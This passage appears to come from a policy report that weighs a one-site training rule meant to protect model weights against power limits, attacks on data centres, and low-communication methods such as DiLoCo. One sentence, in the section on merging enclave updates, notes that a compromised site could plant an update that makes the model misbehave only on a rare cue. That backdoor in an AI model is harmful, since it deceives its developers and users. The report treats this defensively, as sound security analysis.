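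The task force says developers can keep the friction small if they design for it early. A company that builds its research software around signed tools from the start would avoid rewriting it under pressure, and could train its reviewers on real requests before any model needs SL5 protection. Staff at the Institute for Security and Technology think that, on the current path, automated AI research will probably arrive before SL5 does, which leaves little time for this. According to MATS, a research training programme, the lead author's team is now building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with leading AI companies. Measuring how long approvals take there, and how many experiments need one, would provide real numbers to replace the invented ones above.

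## Why is training spread over several sites, and how large can one site be?

Developers spread training over several sites mainly because they can't get enough electricity for the largest runs in one place. The one-site rule would forbid spreading the training of a covered model. How much the rule would limit developers depends on how large a single site can become and how soon the largest runs will need more than one.

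### Why developers want more than one site

One gigawatt (GW) can power about 370,000 NVIDIA GB200 chips and their cooling, based on figures in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*. Few places can supply that much to one customer. The head of NextEra, the largest US utility, said some sites could readily support 1 GW, but that 5 GW would "take some work".

Grid connection requests for loads above 200 megawatts (MW) take more than 55 months to process. Utilities also hesitate to build lines for a customer that may go bankrupt or need less power than it expected, so they may prefer smaller contracts in several regions. Even the strongest US transmission corridors carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts (GW) over long distances.

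A developer can avoid the queue by generating its own power. In 2025, Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data centre with more than 1 GW of off-grid generation. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) now describes proposals for campuses of several gigawatts that would generate their own power off-grid. Many of these may be delayed or never built, and EPRI (2026), an American electricity research institute, advises against treating announced capacity as a near-term forecast.

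A lot of existing generating capacity sits idle, but each plant has only a small amount to spare. One gas plant in Maryland has about 800 MW to spare because it runs only when local demand peaks. Epoch AI picked 23 such plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 MW to spare, and worked out how data centres beside them could share one 10 GW training run. Connecting the data centres would take 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. The network would cost about $410 million in total, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

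Each link in this plan would carry 6 petabits (6 × 10¹⁵ bits) per second in both directions. An outbound cap of 25,000 bits per second is 240 billion times lower, so no adjustment of the cap could accommodate such a run.

Developers also want to use the chips they already have. Epoch AI measures a site's computing capacity in H100 equivalents, the number of NVIDIA H100 chips that would match it. Its estimates and projections for August 2026 list 15 working sites for Google DeepMind, with about 2.2 million H100 equivalents in total. The largest has 310,000, or 14%. Much of this capacity probably serves users or runs experiments, but if Google were confined to one site, it would still have to train on a much smaller share of its chips than a company with one large campus.

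Epoch AI still expects developers to prefer single campuses as long as they can get enough power. Long links add points of failure and complicate the software, and every extra site needs its own permits and skilled workers. A single campus can also run any future training method, even one that needs far more communication than today's. A single-site rule would therefore forbid something many developers would rather avoid anyway, at least for now.

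### What developers have announced and what they have shown

Google's first Gemini models are the earliest well-known case of training across several sites. According to the technical report *Gemini* (2023), Google trained Gemini Ultra on its own TPUv4 chips in multiple data centres. The engineers divided the model among the chips inside each SuperPod, a tightly connected group, and gave each SuperPod a different share of the training data. The SuperPods synchronised over Google's network in the standard way. More than a year later, it was still unclear how many sites Google had used or how far apart they were, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

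Google trained Gemini 2.5 on several pods of 8,960 TPUv5p chips each, "distributed across multiple datacenters" (*Gemini 2.5*, 2025). Epoch AI estimated from the model's likely training compute that Google needed between 2 and 20 pods. It suspects that they were in two to four neighbouring buildings, perhaps all on Google's campus in New Albany, Ohio. If they were all on one campus, the run might have complied with the one-site rule.

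NVIDIA trained Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion parameters, on 3,072 chips in one data centre, and then split the work about equally between two data centres roughly 1,000 kilometres apart. NVIDIA reports that the split run reached more than 96% of the single-site speed. This is good evidence that distance alone is no great obstacle, but the test was small compared with the largest single site, which already had about 200,000 H100 equivalents in February 2025.

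Google DeepMind (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Sending one gradient of the example model at 5 gigabits per second would take 53 minutes, so the team used a training method that needs much less communication.

Microsoft has made the largest claims. In November 2025 it announced that it had linked its new Fairwater data centre in Atlanta to another in Wisconsin, roughly 700 miles (1,100 kilometres) away according to GeekWire. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* attributes the distance to the availability of land and power, and says the work now has to be spread across sites. *Infinite scale* (2025) adds that the network connects older supercomputers, so developers can combine several generations of chips.

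Light takes about 6 milliseconds to travel 1,100 kilometres through fibre, whereas Epoch AI allows about 5 seconds for each training step in its 10 GW plan. The capacity of the link therefore matters far more than the delay. Microsoft says it has deployed 120,000 miles of dedicated fibre but does not state the capacity of the connection between the two sites.

Microsoft also did not name any model trained across both sites in its announcement. It said the linked sites would support models with hundreds of trillions of parameters and finish jobs in weeks that had taken months. Epoch AI estimates that the Wisconsin site still had no working AI capacity in late January 2026 and had about 450,000 H100 equivalents by mid-April. These dates can be off by months, but they suggest that no one had yet trained anything large across the two sites when Microsoft made the announcement.

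| Project | What ran, or would run | Distance between sites | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | Google's largest model of 2023 | Not published | Completed, according to Google |
| Gemini 2.5 | A leading model of 2025 | Perhaps neighbouring buildings | Completed, according to Google |
| Nemotron-4 340B | Speed test on 3,072 chips | About 1,000 km | Demonstrated by NVIDIA |
| Google DeepMind's 2026 run | Model with 12 billion parameters | Four US regions | Demonstrated with a low-communication method |
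| Fairwater | Models with up to hundreds of trillions of parameters | About 1,100 km | Link announced; no jointly trained model named |

Epoch AI concluded in 2026 that training clusters spanning several campuses were uncommon and that developers had demonstrated them only below the scale of the largest runs. A developer that adopted the one-site rule today would therefore give up an option that it may need later but that its current best model probably does not depend on.

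### How large are the largest sites?

The largest AI data centre in November 2026 was Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, with a capacity of about 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee had about 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, about 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average.

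These figures are for IT power, which covers the computing hardware but not its cooling. Epoch AI infers many of them from permits and satellite images of cooling equipment, and expects an estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. New Carlisle could therefore easily have anything from 740 to 1,450 MW, and Colossus 2 might be the larger site. That month, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* still called Colossus 2 the world's largest AI data centre by computing capacity.

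The largest campuses under construction would roughly double these sizes by 2028.

| Planned campus | IT power when complete | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 MW | 2028 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,925 MW | 2028 |
| OpenAI Stargate New Mexico | 1,750 MW | 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion | 1,632 MW | 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,531 MW | 2027 |

For large cloud companies, Epoch AI usually adds 20% for cooling and other losses at peak, which brings Fairwater Wisconsin to about 2.7 GW in total.

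Computing capacity grows faster than power because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of the largest single site has grown about 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. When Epoch AI varied the uncertain inputs, the growth rate ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year. It expects no site to exceed Colossus 2's capacity by much until the second half of 2027, but expects the largest site to have more than three times that capacity by early 2028.

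### When will the largest runs need more than one campus?

In 2025, the largest training runs needed about 100 to 150 MW each. The best-known forecast, *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) by EPRI with Epoch AI, projects 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030, as S&P Global reported.

On these numbers, the largest planned campus could still hold the largest run in 2028. The forecast doesn't give a range for 2029, but steady growth from 2028 to 2030 would put the largest run at 2 to 5.7 GW that year. Most of that range is above Fairwater Wisconsin's 2.7 GW, and by 2030 even the lowest forecast exceeds it. So 2029 is the most likely year for the largest run to outgrow the largest campus now under construction.

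Comparing computing capacity gives a similar result for the years before that. In 2025, Epoch AI projected that the largest training run in 2027 could use about 2.5 million H100 equivalents. A campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, is scheduled to have 3.5 million by November 2027.

The forecasters are not very sure of these figures, and their range for 2030 spans a factor of four. They expect power demand to grow 2.2-fold to 2.9-fold a year, but Epoch AI cautions that limits on run length might slow the growth of training compute instead of pushing developers to build larger clusters. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports a second forecast, that the leading AI supercomputer will need 9 GW in June 2030. This falls inside the first range, but it is also by Epoch AI and so adds little independent support.

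The size of future campuses is also uncertain. Epoch AI includes a planned site only after construction has started, and construction may not have started yet on some campuses that will operate in 2030. The developer Crusoe claims that its Wyoming site, planned at 1.8 GW, could grow to 10 GW. If it did, most of the forecast range for 2030 would fit on one campus.

An individual developer could reach the limit much sooner, because only one or two companies will have the largest campus and the others will have smaller ones. None of the sources on these campuses describes one built to SL5 requirements, which are hard to retrofit. A covered model would be limited to the largest site that meets the standard, which could be far below 2 GW in 2028.

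### What would a developer with three sites lose?

Suppose a developer has three 1 GW sites with the same chips. The rule would limit a single training run to 1 GW instead of 3 GW, so the largest run the developer could do in a given time would shrink to a third of the size.

One way to judge this loss is to ask how long ordinary growth takes to make up for it. If computing capacity grows by a factor of g each year and the developer has n equal sites, the delay in years is

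ln n / ln g

If training compute grows fivefold a year, a threefold cut in compute causes a delay of ln 3 / ln 5 = 0.68 years, or about eight months. At the 3.3-fold annual growth of the largest single sites, the delay is 11 months. With ten equal sites, confinement to one would cause a delay of 17 months at the faster rate and 23 months at the slower one.

The developer could also train for longer on one site. A 100-day run on three sites would take 300 days on one, and a competitor could start a newer model with better methods during the extra 200 days. Epoch AI expects the largest runs to lengthen by only 10% to 20% a year, so tripling the duration would be a big departure from that trend.

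Both calculations assume that the developer wants to use all its power for one run, which may be wrong. Filling one of the three sites for 100 days takes (1/3) × (100/365), or about 9% of the computing that all three can do in a year. Filling all three for as long takes about 27%. If final training runs take only about 12% of a developer's research and development compute, as Epoch AI estimated for MiniMax, a single site would be nearly enough for them, and the rule would delay them by much less than eight months. But an estimate for one small company is weak evidence, and the share could rise.

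The other two sites can still run copies of the finished model for the developer's own researchers, train separate models or carry out small experiments. Machines outside the SL5 Network can also serve lower-risk models to the public. The two sites may also help with reinforcement learning, since producing rollouts is easier to divide among sites than pre-training is.

A developer that plans for the rule from the start might build one 3 GW campus instead of three smaller ones. That would avoid the loss, but the campus would face the longest waits for a grid connection and depend on power plants and transmission lines that few regions have.

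### What counts as one facility?

All the site sizes above assume that a whole campus counts as one facility. Epoch AI defines a data centre as one or more buildings near each other (as a rule of thumb, within 10 kilometres) with a shared owner or operator. The buildings don't have to be networked together. This definition is for counting data centres, and the SL5 draft gives no definition of its own.

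How a facility is defined could matter more than the rule itself. Suppose ten equal buildings share a 1 GW campus. A training run can use the full 1 GW if the campus counts as one facility, but only 100 MW if each building counts separately. The largest runs already needed about 100 MW in 2025.

Thiergart and colleagues seem to favour the campus, since they require protected conduit for enclave traffic between buildings. It is harder to settle how far apart those buildings may be. Epoch AI lists Google's sites in Omaha, Papillion and Council Bluffs as separate data centres, although all three are in the same metropolitan area. Together they had about 380,000 H100 equivalents by mid-2026, more than any single Google site. If Google laid protected conduit between them, it is unclear whether they would count as one facility, because the conduit would cross public roads and a river, where a spy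 could work on it without first getting past a fence.

A practical definition of a site could require one guarded perimeter with every enclave cable inside it. The 5-minute alarm response limits the size somewhat, because a guard driving at 60 kilometres per hour covers 5 kilometres in that time. A large campus can have several guard posts, however. Defining a site by distance alone would be easier but worse for security, because two buildings 500 metres apart with a public street between them may be more exposed than two buildings 3 kilometres apart on closed land.

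### One site is also a single target

Keeping a model at one site makes it easier to guard against theft but also easier to destroy. An adversary that can't steal a rival's model may try to delay it instead. Thiergart and colleagues list availability among their security objectives, alongside secrecy and integrity, so by their standard an attack that only stops the work is still a security failure.

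On 1 March 2026, Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a downed drone damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. The attacks caused outages in the region. About a month later, Iran named Microsoft, Google, Meta and other American companies as possible targets, and then threatened the $30 billion Stargate data centre in the Emirates, but did not carry out that last threat.

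Epoch AI expects the Emirates site to reach 2 million H100 equivalents by the start of 2028, which would make it one of the largest in the world. Locked doors and radio shielding offer such a site little protection against a missile. A campus in Indiana is much harder for Iran to hit, but its location is just as public. Epoch AI finds such sites with satellite images and building permits, and a state can do the same.

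Attackers can also break into the controls for a rival's cooling and power, which leaves less evidence of who was responsible. Help Net Security describes a model by researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory in which a country reduces a rival's computing capacity this way. The researchers haven't yet turned the model into a numerical simulation, so they can't use it to estimate how likely or how damaging such attacks would be.

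Ordinary power failures can also interrupt training. Microsoft chose the Atlanta site for its reliable grid supply and left out on-site generators and battery backup for the AI chips to save money and time. It expects power to be available 99.99% of the time, which allows about 53 minutes of outage a year. Training can tolerate this because it can resume from a checkpoint, but the figure applies to normal conditions, not to a deliberate attack on the grid connection.

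Linking several sites makes a run safer only if the software can carry on when one of them is lost. Suppose each site independently has a 2% chance per year of a crippling attack or failure. A run that needs all of its three sites then has a 5.9% chance of interruption, compared with 2% for a run at one site, though the chance of losing all three is less than one in 100,000. Google's software for *Gemini 2.5* could carry on after smaller losses. When a group of chips failed, training lost only tens of seconds and then continued at about 97% of full speed.

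Under the one-site rule, a developer can get some of the same protection by keeping a second enclave ready, with enough free chips to continue the run. For the example model, a courier could bring the second enclave a 12-terabyte checkpoint every week. If the first site were destroyed, the developer would then lose at most a week of training progress. The chips and buildings would be a much greater loss. At the prices Epoch AI uses, a 1 GW site costs about $24 billion, and replacing it could take years.

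## Can isolated sites pre-train one model together?

Isolated sites can't pre-train one model in the ordinary way, because they would have to exchange terabytes every few seconds. Couriers could carry updates between them on storage drives, perhaps once a day, but no one seems to have tested pre-training with exchanges that far apart. Thiergart and colleagues warn that training across distant sites "may prove infeasible" under their rule. Their one example of an alternative is exchanging gradients daily on physical media, which they call speculative and suggest for reinforcement learning.

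### How much data would the sites exchange?

In data-parallel training, the ordinary method, all sites average their gradients at every step. A gradient of the example model takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits. If two sites train together and a step takes 10 seconds, each site has to send 1.6 terabits per second and receive as much. With many sites, the usual averaging method nearly doubles the traffic to and from each site.

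Exchanging less often lowers the average rate proportionally. One exchange every 500 steps needs 3.2 gigabits per second, and one a day needs 185 megabits per second. Even the daily rate is far above any cap that would protect the weights. At 1 megabit per second, a single exchange would take 185 days, about twice as long as a 90-day training run.

### Drives have the capacity, but they are slow

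Copying 2 terabytes to a fast drive takes about five minutes, but driving it between sites as far apart as Microsoft's in Atlanta and Wisconsin takes 11 hours at 100 kilometres per hour. Flying is quicker, but staff also have to approve the copy, guard the drive and check it on arrival. Suppose the whole transfer takes 12 hours.

The sites could stop training until the drives arrive. If they train for t hours and then wait for d hours, their chips are idle for d / (t + d) of the time. With a daily exchange and a 12-hour transfer, the chips are idle half the time. A weekly exchange cuts that to 7%, but the sites then take about 56,000 steps between exchanges. The sites could use the waiting time for other work, such as inference, but that wouldn't speed up the training run.

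The sites could also keep training while the drives are in transit, so no chips would be idle. At 10 seconds per step, they would take 86,400 / 10 = 8,640 steps between daily exchanges, and exchange updates about 90 times in a 90-day run. But each update would be 12 hours, or 4,320 steps, out of date when it arrived.

More sites complicate the logistics. Four sites that each send a drive to every other site need 12 deliveries a day. If one of the four collects the updates, averages them and sends back the result, six deliveries are enough, but each round takes two trips in a row.

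Exchanging drives would be easier between sites that are close to each other. If a transfer takes three hours in all, two sites could exchange drives every 1,080 steps. This might suit a cluster like Google's separate data centres around Omaha. It would also require 720 rounds of deliveries in 90 days, and every drive would need as much protection as the weights.

### How DiLoCo trains with rare exchanges

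The best-known method for training with rare exchanges is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. It has an inner and an outer optimisation.

In the inner optimisation, every site starts from the same weights θ and trains its own copy for H steps on its own share of the data. This is ordinary training, and the sites have no contact during it. Site m ends up with weights θₘ and calculates how far they have moved:

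Δₘ = θ − θₘ

The sites then exchange these differences and average them, Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δ_M) / M, where M is the number of sites. The outer optimisation treats this average as if it were a gradient and applies it to the weights from which the sites started:

v ← μv + Δ

θ ← θ − η(Δ + μv)

Here v, called momentum, is a running total of earlier differences. μ sets how much of the old total carries over, and η is the outer learning rate. All sites continue training from the new θ.

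Suppose one weight starts at 0.50, and two sites move it to 0.56 and 0.52. The differences are −0.06 and −0.02, and their average is −0.04. With μ = 0 and η = 1, the new value is 0.54, the plain average of the two sites' values. With μ = 0.9 and η = 0.4, the first round moves the weight only to 0.53, but if later rounds produce the same average difference, the change per round grows towards 0.16. Momentum therefore strengthens changes that continue in the same direction over successive rounds. In the 2023 experiments, it gave better models than plain averaging.

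Each site keeps its own Adam averages from round to round, so a drive only has to carry the differences. For the example model, that would be 2 terabytes instead of a 12-terabyte checkpoint.

### What the first experiments found

Douillard, Feng and colleagues tested models with 60 million to 400 million parameters. In the main experiment, they trained a 150-million-parameter model in the ordinary way for 24,000 steps. They then trained eight copies for another 64,000 steps, with an exchange every 500 steps. The distance between the copies doesn't affect the quality of the model, so an experiment like this can test the method without putting them far apart.

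The final model had a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training on the same amount of data. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model's predictions are, and a perplexity of 15 means they are as uncertain as a choice among 15 equally likely tokens. Ordinary training reached 14.72 when it used the same data in eight times as many steps, but that took eight times as long.

The team also varied the interval between exchanges from 50 to 2,000 steps. Exchanging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. They described the loss of quality as very mild up to 1,000 steps, but did not say the same of 2,000. They chose 500 for their other experiments.

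These models are tiny by current standards. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) tested how DiLoCo performs as models grow. They compared it with ordinary training at nine sizes from 35 million to 10 billion parameters, mostly with an exchange every 30 steps. With eight copies, DiLoCo's loss (the logarithm of perplexity) was 3.9% higher than ordinary training's at 35 million parameters, but only 1.1% higher at 2.4 billion. At 10 billion parameters, it was 0.19% lower with two copies and 0.29% higher with four.

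There is reason to doubt that this trend extends to the example model. At 10 billion parameters, the formulas that Charles and colleagues fitted to their smaller models give DiLoCo with four copies a loss about 0.4% lower than that of ordinary training, but the measured loss was 0.29% higher. At one trillion parameters, 100 times the size of the largest model they trained, the same formulas give a loss about 2% lower.

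The study also tried intervals of up to 300 steps. Loss rose as the interval grew beyond five steps, but it rose less for larger models. This is the most encouraging result for using drives, since the example model is very large. However, 300 steps is only 50 minutes of training at 10 seconds per step.

### Can training tolerate updates that arrive late?

*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) changed the method in three ways. The copies exchange only a few layers at a time, which avoids spikes in traffic. They store each number in the differences with 4 bits. They also keep training during an exchange, and each copy later blends the shared result with its current weights.

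Researchers tested Streaming DiLoCo on models with up to 4 billion parameters, using two copies of the model in the main experiments. When they trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 250 billion tokens, Streaming DiLoCo exchanged each layer every 100 steps and reached a loss of 2.45, the same as ordinary training. Ordinary training exchanged 4,418 terabytes between the copies, while Streaming DiLoCo exchanged 11.

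The first two changes would help couriers little, because a drive has ample space. The third would let the sites train while the drives travel. In a test with 500 million parameters, updates that arrived up to 10 steps late raised the loss by less than 0.2%, and the team recommends a limit of five steps. A 12-hour trip makes the example model's updates 4,320 steps late, so the 10-step result is almost no guide to how that delay would affect the loss.

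Asynchronous versions let each site work at its own speed. In Google's newest, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, 2026), each group of chips, called a learner, trains without waiting for the others. A central synchroniser collects one part of the model at a time from the learners that are ready, averages these parts and sends the result back. Learners that have processed more data count for more in the average. Under the one-site rule, the synchroniser would also have to be in a weight enclave, because it holds the whole model.

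The Google team tested this with eight learners, exchanging each part of the model every 24 steps. A 5-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 69.8% on text benchmarks, compared with 70.1% for ordinary training. The two methods' scores were also close for models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Results were similar for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token (up to 3.8 billion in these tests).

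Another of the team's experiments, which combined two generations of chips running at different speeds, showed how easily asynchrony can reduce quality. A 2-billion-parameter model scored 51.4% on the text benchmarks when the synchroniser acted as soon as any one learner was ready, and 54.4% when it waited for all eight. A short extra wait to let more learners join each average raised the score to 55.3% without leaving chips idle. That wait lasted at most about one training step, whereas a courier would take thousands of steps.

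*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the 12-billion-parameter run across four US regions finished more than 20 times faster than it would have with conventional synchronisation. The announcement gives no separate benchmark scores for that model. In its simulation of eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second and ordinary training needed 198. Even the lower figure is 840 times a cap of 1 megabit per second.

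*HeLoCo* (2026) examines how late updates cause problems. The shared model keeps changing while an update is in transit, so parts of the update may conflict with the current direction of training. Correcting these parts reduced loss by up to 7.5% compared with a simpler asynchronous method. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) lets the copies of the model remain slightly different after each exchange, which reduces the time they spend waiting for one another. Both methods are meant for slow or unreliable networks, and neither result covers delays of many hours.

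### The largest runs over the internet

The largest models trained with infrequent exchanges of updates come from projects that link computers over the ordinary internet. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Up to 20 participants, each with at least eight NVIDIA B200 chips, contributed to each round. They trained for 30 steps over 20 minutes, then exchanged updates in about 70 seconds, so the chips were computing about 94.5% of the time.

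The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model picks the sensible ending of a short passage, it scored 80.6% to LLaMA-2's 84.3%. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't controlled, because the models had different data and training methods. LLaMA-2 also dates from 2023. The run shows that training at this size can work, but not how much the rare exchanges reduced the model's quality.

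Two earlier projects that trained models over the internet did worse. INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion parameters, exchanged updates every 100 steps among up to 14 participants and scored 32.7% on MMLU. Psyche Consilience, with 40 billion parameters, scored 24.2%, about the same as guessing. Consilience exchanged small updates at every step, so its poor score isn't evidence against long intervals between exchanges.

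If enclaves merge their updates, one compromised site can damage the model everywhere. Covenant-72B faced the same problem because it accepted updates from strangers. Its software tested a sample of the updates by measuring whether they improved the model's predictions on a small amount of data, and it limited the influence of unusually large updates. Enclaves could do the same before merging the updates from a drive. This would catch a broken or clumsy update, but probably not one that makes the model misbehave only when it sees a rare cue.

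| Experiment | Model size | Copies | Steps between exchanges | Result against ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo, 2023 | 150 million | 8 | 500 | Perplexity 15.02, against 15.30 |
| Streaming DiLoCo, 2025 | 1 billion | 2 | 100 | Loss 2.45 for both |
| DiLoCo scaling study, 2025 | 10 billion | 2 | 30 | Loss 0.19% lower |
| DiLoCo scaling study, 2025 | 10 billion | 4 | 30 | Loss 0.29% higher |
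| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Up to 14 | 100 | No controlled comparison |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | Up to 20 | 30 | No controlled comparison |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 2026 | 5 billion | 8 | 24 | 69.8% on text benchmarks, against 70.1% |

### How far beyond the tests is a daily exchange?

No experiment in the table comes close to the example in both model size and steps between exchanges. A daily exchange means 8,640 steps between updates, about four times the longest interval tested, which was 2,000 steps. The model in that test had 150 million parameters, and the example model has more than 6,000 times as many. The example model is also 14 times the size of Covenant-72B, the largest model in the table, and would go 288 times as many steps between exchanges.

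However, counting steps may exaggerate the gap. In the 2023 experiment, a 2,000-step interval was about 3% of the 64,000 steps, so there were only 32 exchanges. A day is about 1% of a 90-day run. A daily exchange could therefore be within the tested range if the copies' drift matters relative to the whole course of training. Charles and colleagues' finding that larger models train best with smaller changes per step gives this view some support, but nobody has shown that the interval's share of the run is the right measure.

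The developer could also take fewer, larger steps, though the updates would still arrive hours late. Covenant-72B's steps took 40 seconds each, or 2,160 a day. DiLoCo seems well suited to larger steps, because Charles and colleagues found that it works with larger batches than ordinary training does.

Research on longer intervals has so far brought only modest improvements. In *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026), eight copies of a model with 178 million parameters reached a loss of 2.950 with an exchange every 30 steps and 3.008 with one every 240. IsoLoCo, a better way of merging the copies, lowered these losses to 2.889 and 2.991. The improvement was smaller at the longer interval (0.017, compared with 0.061), and exchanges by courier would need long intervals.

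Two equal sites would do better together than one alone only if the rare exchanges between them raised the loss by less than about 3.4%. This limit comes from the formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to ordinary training, in which loss is proportional to N^−0.0953, where N is the number of parameters. They increased the data in proportion to N, so the computing grows with N², and halving it raises the loss by a factor of 2^(0.0953/2) ≈ 1.034. With three equal sites, the limit is about 5.4%.

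These limits are extrapolations, since the formula comes from models with at most 2.4 billion parameters, but they still help in judging the experiments. By this formula, the 2% rise from 2.950 to 3.008 is equivalent to losing a third of the computing, so a developer with eight sites would get the benefit of about five.

### Could compressed updates pass under the cap?

If updates were small enough to stay under the cap, the sites could perhaps send them through the wider SL5 Network instead of by courier.

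Covenant-72B used SparseLoCo, a method described in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025). Each participant sends only the 64 largest of every 4,096 numbers in an update, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. It stores what it leaves out locally and adds most of it to the next update, so small changes that persist are eventually sent. An update of the example model would be 10¹² / 64 × 14 ≈ 2.2 × 10¹¹ bits, or 27 gigabytes.

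| Interval | Full update (2 TB) | 4 bits per weight (0.5 TB) | SparseLoCo (27 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 10-second step | 1.6 Tbit/s | 400 Gbit/s | 22 Gbit/s |
| Every 500 steps | 3.2 Gbit/s | 800 Mbit/s | 44 Mbit/s |
| Once a day | 185 Mbit/s | 46 Mbit/s | 2.5 Mbit/s |

The table shows only the traffic. Researchers haven't tested SparseLoCo on a model of this size or with daily exchanges.

Even a 27-gigabyte update is too large for a strict cap. Suppose the developer sets the cap so that the smallest useful copy of the weights would take a certain time to leave. One exchange then takes

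time for one exchange = time to steal the weights × size of update / size of smallest useful copy

If bandwidth is capped so that copying 0.5 terabytes of weights takes five years, sending a 27-gigabyte update takes 5 × 27 / 500 = 0.27 years, or about 100 days. A daily exchange would require updates about 100 times smaller, or roughly 0.002 bits per weight. At a looser cap of 1 megabit per second, the sites could exchange an update every two and a half days, but this would leave no bandwidth for researchers.

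Better compression doesn't remove this conflict, because smaller updates also let a thief with an old checkpoint bring it up to date faster. The developer would then have to lower the cap.

*SPICE* (2026) looks at how best to use a limited connection when there are many copies. Sending fewer numbers to more copies gave better models than sending more numbers to fewer copies. A developer with several enclaves might use the same approach but would still have to keep each enclave's total traffic under the cap.

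### Training experts separately

The sites could exchange even less by training separate models and combining them later. Each site might start from the same early checkpoint and train its copy on a different subject, such as software at one site and biology at another. Couriers would then take the finished models to one enclave. A small program there could send each question to the most suitable model, or engineers could combine them into one larger model and train it briefly as a whole.

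The rule permits training a separate expert at each site, and no chips have to wait for a delivery during training. But each expert gets only one site's computing and can't benefit from what the others learn after they separate. A question about gene-sequencing software, for example, might need the knowledge of two experts. Keeping three experts the size of the example model ready for use would also take 6 terabytes of memory, three times as much as a single model.

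The DiLoCo experiments don't measure how much this approach would reduce quality. Douillard and colleagues mention a compromise called DiPaCo, in which sites train overlapping parts of a larger model and exchange each part only with the other sites that train it. That reduces traffic but brings back the problem of regular exchanges.

### Averaging finished models

A simpler way to combine models is to average their weights once, at the end. The rule also permits this method, which leaves no chips idle during training.

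Averaging two models trained from different random starting weights generally doesn't work. A unit that responds to French text in one model may respond to numbers in the other, so their average may do neither job well. Units are more likely to keep matching roles in models that start from the same checkpoint. Douillard and colleagues cite research in which averaging several fine-tuned versions of one pre-trained model gave a good combined model.

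Pre-training changes the weights much more than fine-tuning does. Averaging the copies once, at the end, is the same as running DiLoCo with one outer step. In 2023, Douillard, Feng and colleagues called this sub-optimal, though they did not report how much worse it performs. In the example run, the copies would drift apart for about 778,000 steps before being averaged. Averaging finished models therefore looks more useful for combining fine-tuned versions than for dividing pre-training between sites.

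### Moving the training from site to site

Training at one site at a time poses the least risk to quality. The first site completes part of the run, couriers carry the checkpoint to the second, and the second continues. If the checkpoint is complete and both sites use the same settings, the model should be as good as one trained at a single site. The rule permits the transfer, and two 12-hour transfers of 12 terabytes each would add one day to a 90-day run.

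Sites that take turns training a model don't finish it any faster than one site would, because only one of them works on it at a time. If a model needs 270 days of training at one site, three equal sites taking turns also need about 270 days. But the waiting sites can train other models. With three models at different stages, all three sites stay busy and the developer completes a model every 90 days on average, though each model still takes 270 days.

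Working in turn is most useful when sites differ. A developer could start a run at its existing site and move to a larger one when that opens, or pre-train at one site and do reinforcement learning at another.

The developer could also combine this approach with DiLoCo by starting at one site and adding the others near the end. Training programs usually reduce the learning rate during a run, so late steps change the weights less and the copies drift apart more slowly. *AutoLoCo* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier rule that sets the interval between synchronizations in inverse proportion to the square of the learning rate. If 500 steps were safe at the highest rate, this rule would allow 8,640 once the rate had fallen to 24% of its peak. On a common schedule that follows a cosine curve down to a tenth of the peak, the rate reaches that level about three-quarters of the way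 through the run.

With three equal sites, one would do the first three quarters alone, and all three would share the last quarter with a daily exchange. The run would use 0.75 + 3 × 0.25 = 1.5 times the computing of a single site in the same time, compared with three times for ordinary joint training. This is an extrapolation, and it ignores the delay of the drives. When He and colleagues let their software adjust the interval during training, it reduced the number of exchanges by 27%. The model they pre-trained had only 215 million parameters. The plan for the example model would need an interval 17 times as long.

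## Can reinforcement learning and inference be spread over isolated sites?

Inference can run at many isolated sites, because copies of a finished model don't need to exchange anything. Reinforcement learning is harder to spread out, because the machines that produce rollouts need fairly recent weights. Couriers may still work better for reinforcement learning than for pre-training, since each step of a large reinforcement learning run can take hours, while a pre-training step takes seconds.

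### Separate copies for inference

Once couriers have delivered the weights to several enclaves, or to several of RAND's secure inference data centres, each site can work on its own. An answer depends only on the request and the weights, so ten sites can handle ten times as many requests as one.

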